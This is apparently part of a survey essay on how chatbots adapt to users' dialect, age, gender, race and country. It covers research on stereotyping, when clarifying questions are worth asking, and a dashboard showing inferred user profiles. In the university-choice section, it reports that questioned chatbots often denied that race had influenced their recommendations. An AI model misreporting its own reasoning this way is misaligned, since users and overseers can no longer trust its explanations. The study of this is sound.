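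### Training a model to match, but not too much

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tried to train models to match a user's dialect without exaggerating it. They wrote each request in a dialect and in Standard English, and measured

convergence = [D(replies to dialect) − D(replies to standard)] / [D(dialect requests) − D(standard requests)]

Here D is the share of possible places for a dialect feature that contain one, not counting phrases the reply copied from the request. A score of 0 means the model writes the same way to both users, and a score of 1 means its replies differ as much as the requests do.

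Their method, *calibrated accommodation pairs*, shows the model two replies with the same content and trains it to prefer one of them. There are three kinds of pair:

- For a dialect speaker, prefer a reply with about as much dialect as the request to a reply in Standard English.
- For a dialect speaker, prefer that same matched reply to one with dialect in every sentence.
- For a Standard English speaker, prefer a standard reply to one with dialect in every sentence.

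With a small model, OLMo-2-1B, this raised convergence from nearly zero to 0.18 on dialect features that weren't in the training pairs. Standard English speakers still got almost no dialect (0.01 features per 100 words). Simply rewarding dialect replies over standard ones worked much less well. It put 0.57 features per 100 words into replies to Standard English speakers and gave Singlish speakers 2.6 times as much Singlish as they had used.

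The calibrated method still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. It reached 79% of the user's dialect level for Singlish but only 17% for African American English, and it didn't reliably use more dialect with people who used more. It also still used some dialect with users who wrote "Please answer in Standard English", a serious fault given how strongly Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted a choice. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, convergence rose by only 0.017.

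Trained annotators checked samples of the replies, but the study didn't ask dialect speakers in general whether they liked the replies. Kou and colleagues say that speakers should decide whether a model replies in their dialect. Until someone surveys speakers about these replies, a higher convergence score isn't evidence of a better answer.

### Adaptation that the user asked for

One approach is to count adaptation as helpful only when the user requests it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test eight speech models. In one part, the models heard a speaker and chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation, without being asked to consider the speaker's age or gender. In the other, they were instructed to adapt to the voice, for example by choosing between identical razors labelled "Men's" and "Women's", or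 by answering in a style suited to a child or an adult.

Models that adapted more to gender on request also tended to stereotype more when no one had asked them to adapt, though the pattern was weaker for age. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule. A model can also choose the right razor just by recognizing a voice, without judging what the person needs.

Comparing each model with itself gives more convincing evidence. When the researchers added the speaker's gender or age as text, the models generally adapted better when asked to, but they also made more stereotypical choices. These choices rose by 4.7 percentage points for women and 3.4 for men, and by 20.1 for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones. Qwen3-Omni could identify 88% of elderly speakers by voice, yet it chose the stereotypical continuation only 53% of the time. When the text stated the speaker's age, that figure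 rose to 85%. A model can therefore look fair because it isn't using the cues in a speaker's voice, and making it adapt more to users may expose stereotypes it already had.

The rule makes measurement easier, but it is too strict for giving advice. The 17-year-old who wants to get in shape hasn't asked the chatbot to take anorexia into account, and may not want it to.

### Tests for acceptable adaptation

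Five questions help to separate useful adaptation from stereotyping:

1. *Relevance:* would the best answer change if the user had this trait? A history of anorexia changes dieting advice, but it has no bearing on how to fix a printer.
2. *Disclosure:* did the user reveal the trait, and did they do so for this purpose? Someone may mention a church to explain a busy Sunday without wanting religious advice.
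3. *Accuracy:* how likely is the guess to be right about this person? The model has to be right twice, first about the user's group and then about what this member of the group wants.
4. *Cost of error:* how much harm would a wrong guess do, compared with the harm of ignoring a right one?
5. *Openness:* can the user see that the answer has changed, and change it back?

Accuracy and cost belong together. If p is the chance that the adapted answer suits the user, B the benefit when it does and C the cost when it doesn't, adapting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

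p > C / (B + C)

When ignoring a trait could put someone in hospital and a wrong guess costs only an unnecessary sentence, a small p is enough.

This sum leaves out rights and consent. Jin and colleagues include them by taking a question from each of three schools of moral philosophy. The consequentialist question is whether the adapted answer does more good, for whom and over what period. The question from deontology, the ethics of duties, is whether using the trait would break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination. The contractualist question is whether people would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented.

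They judge that adapting to American or British culture is good and that writing worse essays for dialect speakers is bad. They give a mixed verdict on telling people with false beliefs what they want to hear, because it pleases the user but harms society. Their framework reduces deontology to legal compliance, which is rather narrow, since a chatbot can demean someone without breaking any law. It also provides no way to decide what to do when the ethical schools conflict. For example, inferring an eating disorder from a few hints might prevent harm, but many people would object to a chatbot guessing at their medical history.

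### A worked case: choosing a university

Kantharuban and colleagues describe a school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. In one version, the student reveals nothing about race. In another, they mention volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities. In a third, they say they are Black. Should the chatbot recommend historically Black colleges, which were founded to educate Black Americans?

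The trait is relevant, because some students want to attend such a college and others don't. To check accuracy, suppose 30% of Black students and 5% of other students would want one on their list. If 60% of the volunteers are Black, the chance that this volunteer wants one is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20%, so even a fairly good guess about race is a poor guide to what the student wants.

The cost depends on what the chatbot does with the guess. Building the whole list around historically Black colleges might hurt an uninterested student as much as it helps an interested one, so it needs a p above 50%. Adding one such college to a longer list costs an uninterested student very little. If that cost is a ninth of the benefit, p only has to exceed 10%. (All these figures are invented.)

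| What the student reveals | Chance of wanting such a college | Add one? | Build the list around them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race | 8% | no | no |
| The volunteering | 20% | yes | no |
| "I am Black", in passing | 30% | yes | no |
| "Keep in mind, I am Black" | 60% | yes | yes |

The first row assumes that 12% of all students asking are Black. In the last two rows, the chatbot knows the student's race for certain. They differ only because the student in the fourth row says "keep in mind", which makes the disclosure a request. The third row also applies to a chatbot that remembers a student's race from an old conversation, however sure it is. Even in the fourth row, the chatbot should choose colleges by grades, subject and budget, or every Black student will get the same list.

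To be open with the user, the chatbot has to explain the addition. For the volunteer, it could write that it included Howard University because of the student's work with Black communities, and offer to swap it for something else. That reason refers to what the student said without announcing a guess about race. The chatbot has to give the reason with the recommendation, because the chatbots that Kantharuban and colleagues questioned afterwards often denied that race had played any part.

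## What should a model do when it does not know who is asking?

Developers write down some of their models' assumptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule for ambiguous requests called "Assume best intentions". By default, the model should assume that users mean well, have goals "similar to an average, reasonable human being", and weakly prefer things like kindness and truth. For example, if someone types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain when insiders may lawfully trade their company's shares, rather than refuse because some insider trading is a crime.

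Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes an example from the constitution in which someone asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Claude should assume good intent and give the information for safety's sake, but be more hesitant if the person asks for instructions to make the gas. A request worded that way is more likely to come from someone who means harm.

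For age, OpenAI chose a more cautious default. It announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that ChatGPT would start predicting users' ages. Anyone whose age it couldn't predict confidently would get the under-18 version, and adults could then verify their age. This default depends more on the harm a mistake would do than on who is likely to be asking. A 14-year-old who gets the adult version loses protections on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, whereas an adult mistaken for a teenager has to prove their age.

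These written defaults differ from the ones researchers have measured. GPT-4o's answers suited young and middle-aged adults best, not teenagers, and models often assumed that people with personal problems wanted validation. "Assume best intentions" describes the user's goals but not their country. Most people's goals may be similar enough to average, but an average of Ohio's and England's tenancy laws would be wrong in both places. The model therefore has to assume a country, and for legal questions in English it has usually assumed the United States.

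Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI calls the Spec a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and notes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. So researchers can judge a model against a written default, but they still have to measure what the model assumes.

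### When is it worth asking?

Suppose someone asks, "How much notice does my landlord have to give before raising the rent?" As in the football example, 60% of the people who ask are American, 30% British and 10% Australian. To keep the sums short, pretend that each country has a single rule. The model has five options:

- Give the American rule without saying that it is American.
- Give the American rule and say that it applies to the United States.
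- Give the rules for all three countries.
- Give general advice that holds everywhere, such as checking the tenancy agreement.
- Ask where the user lives.

The best option depends on how useful a right answer is, how harmful a wrong one is and how much trouble each option causes the user. The table gives invented values for this question and for "What colour is a football?"

| | Football | Rent |
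|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 10 |
| Wrong answer that the user believes | −1 | −20 |
| General advice | 0 | 5 |
| Trouble of answering a question first | −2 | −2 |
| Trouble of correcting a stated assumption | −3 | −3 |
| Trouble of reading all three answers | −1 | −3 |

Suppose too that three-quarters of the non-American users notice when an answer is labeled as being for Americans. For the rent question, 60% of users then get the right answer at once and score 10 points, 30% correct the model and score 7, and 10% miss the label and lose 20. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1. The same method gives the other averages.

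| Option | Football | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| American answer, unlabelled | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| American answer, labelled | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| All three answers | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| General advice | 0 | 5.0 |
| Ask first | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The model should respond to the rent question with a clarifying question, but answer the football question with a short list, because reading three colours takes hardly any effort.

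Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of a question. If h is the conversation so far, a the question, o the user's reply, y the model's answer and U(y) the value of that answer to the user, then

V(a | h) = E[ max E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max E(U(y) | h)

where each "max" picks the best available answer y, and the outer average runs over the replies the user might give. For rent, the model can always give the right answer once it knows the country, so the first term is 10. The second is 7, the value of listing all three rules. The question is therefore worth 3 points, which is more than the 2 it costs. For the football it is worth only 1. Comparing the rent question with the unlabelled American answer would have put its value at 12, so people who compare asking only with a silent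 guess will overrate it.

On the rent question, the unlabelled answer beats asking a clarifying question only if more than 93% of the users are American. The labelled answer's score depends on how many readers notice the label. If they all did, it would score 8.8 and beat asking.

Asking also works when the model is wrong about its users. If only 30% of them were American, the unlabelled answer's score would fall to −11, but asking would still score 8.

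OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, describes roughly the same calculation in words. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and it should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer. It should ask first when a mistake would be too serious or when it can't tell what the user wants.

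Sometimes one answer suits several kinds of user. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants the model to reply that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user could be a parent with a child listening. That answer is slightly evasive for an adult who asks out of curiosity, but a straight "no" could spoil the story for a child. In Bell's terms, the user is the addressee and the child is a possible auditor.

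### Do models ask when they should?

Models from 2024 and early 2025 hardly ever asked for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. Most of the models caught a majority of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each one was ambiguous. But when the models were told to answer the questions, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made all the models less likely to ask.

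The gap between how often the models recognized ambiguity and how often they asked about it is probably smaller than it looks. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from overusing the label. And the prompt instructed them to answer, which gave them a reason not to reply with a question.

Newer models can ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details and used a model to judge the questions they asked. It reports that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

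People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following instructions rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to and usually acted on a guess, whereas language models sometimes asked. Guessing is less risky for people than for a chatbot, though, because a listener can interrupt as soon as the guess goes wrong.

Developers can train models to judge better when to ask a question. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, its decision to ask or not was correct about 84% of the time. The second figure is more informative, because a model that always asked would score 100% on the first.

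### What questions cost the user

Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results. In a test with database queries, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents often stopped asking too early and did better when the researchers made them continue. But with a target of ten questions, an agent asked on average 4.8 that addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased, because irrelevant replies cluttered the model's context.

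Better questions can reduce the burden. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the original model recovered 28%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses.

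They then had 76 people try to recreate a photograph by describing it to one of the two models and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting images were also slightly closer to the originals. But the conversations contained more words (267 against 195) because both the questions and the answers were longer, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort people saved.

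The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had an answer. Most people can also say which country they live in. They can easily answer questions about income, illness or race too, but may reasonably not want to. A model can often avoid these questions by asking what the person needs instead. "Do you want to keep the cost down?" is more useful than "How much do you earn?", and a rich person who likes cheap hotels can answer it without being misunderstood.

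Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for six everyday decisions, with or without such questions. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement the user had stated. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error about a part of the decision the questions had covered.

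This is a problem for the rent question. A tenant who has just told the model "England" has good reason to assume the answer follows English law, and may not notice an American rule left in it. The earlier calculation left out this risk. If one in ten tenants who answered the model's question got a wrong answer and believed it, asking would score 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 5, which is worse than giving all three rules correctly.

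A model can also answer and ask clarifying questions at the same time. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant that shows its current answer in one column and its questions in another. Users get an answer even if they ignore the questions, and replying can improve it.

### Does it help to state the assumption?

The best recent evidence on stating assumptions, which Wang and Suresh recommend, comes from a study of *deep research agents*, programs that search the web and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began with 176 cases in which a researcher's final request to such an agent contained information missing from the first. In 45% of them, the missing information was the scope, such as the place, period or population. Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from questions in three existing tests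 and gave both versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools.

Removing the scope or the technical terms from a request usually produced reports that fit the original request significantly less well. Removing preferences about the answer, such as a comparison the user wanted, had less effect. The reports' sources supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could check every citation and still not notice that the report answered a different question. The agents' searches also contained more words that came from neither the question nor the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents filled the gaps with expectations learned in training.

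The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and continued without asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports without them.

That comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The agents chose when to state one, and Wen and colleagues suggest they may have done so on the questions where the user's meaning was hardest to guess. A fairer test would have an agent answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to state its assumptions and once without. The study also scored only the first report, so it gave no credit for the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it by replying "I meant Kenya".

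A model needs to state its assumptions before it starts when a mistake would have serious consequences or waste a lot of work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model lists what it will assume, such as non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, before it books anything. A research agent could likewise state the scope it has assumed before spending half an hour on a report.

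### Showing people the model's guess

The options so far deal with one question at a time. In the 2024 work that introduced probes for user attributes, Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed people the probes' readings throughout a conversation. Beside an ordinary chat window, it displayed the chatbot's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four began as "unknown". Users could set an estimate to 100% or 0%, and the system would then steer the model to match and generate a new answer.

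Nineteen people tried the dashboard. Each asked for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard without controls for another and the full dashboard for the third. They described what they were doing as they worked and were interviewed afterwards.

After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, and eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such guesses or that they were so accurate. But all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that the two oldest were under 65. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

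Participants learned more from the controls than from the guesses. Nearly half found biased answers by changing a setting and comparing the results. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three people got more detailed answers with their gender set to male than to female. One woman asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking once she said she was a girl, and another was sad that the settings that produced a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

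Not everybody wanted the chatbot to ignore gender. It kept suggesting dresses to the man planning the Maldives trip, who would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men. Removing all adaptation would have solved the women's problem but not his, which is a good argument for letting users correct the chatbot's guess.

On average, participants rated the idea of seeing the guesses 6.1 out of 7 and the controls 6.0. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were right, although discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. Most participants came from science or technology, and all were in a study about the dashboard, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. It is also unclear how many people would keep checking such a dashboard after the first week.

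### Does showing a profile mean making one?

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, including three who mentioned targeted advertising. A system has to produce a profile before displaying it, so a dashboard meant to protect users could give a company a new record of their age, gender and class.

One participant gave the main reply to this objection. If the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". But her reply assumes that the profile existed before anyone built the dashboard. Garg's comparison with word counts leaves open whether the probes detect the model's own guess about the user or only revealing words. If they detect only words, the dashboard creates the profile instead of showing one the model already had.

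If the model does represent a user's income, the information is spread over thousands of numbers that the software normally discards after answering. Turning it into a readable label, such as "Lower class, 82%", gives a company something it can store, sell or hand over to a court. A user who corrects the label reveals still more, because the correction confirms something they may never have typed. One participant pointed out that people with little money might not like having to select "low" themselves.

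A company could reduce some of these risks by running the probes only when a user opens the panel, deleting the readings when the conversation ends and keeping them away from advertisers. Users would probably also want a button that resets a guess to "unknown", though a button that changed the display but not the answers would be worse than none. A working button may be harder to provide, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that steering models towards "no information" mostly failed to remove their guesses.

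A chatbot can state an assumption without the profile by writing "I've assumed you live in England" in its answer. This reveals only the assumption that matters to the question, and the user can quickly correct it. But it works only for assumptions the model can state. When the chatbot shortened the Maldives trip by two days, its answer didn't indicate that money was a factor, and the user found out only because he could change the setting and compare the answers.
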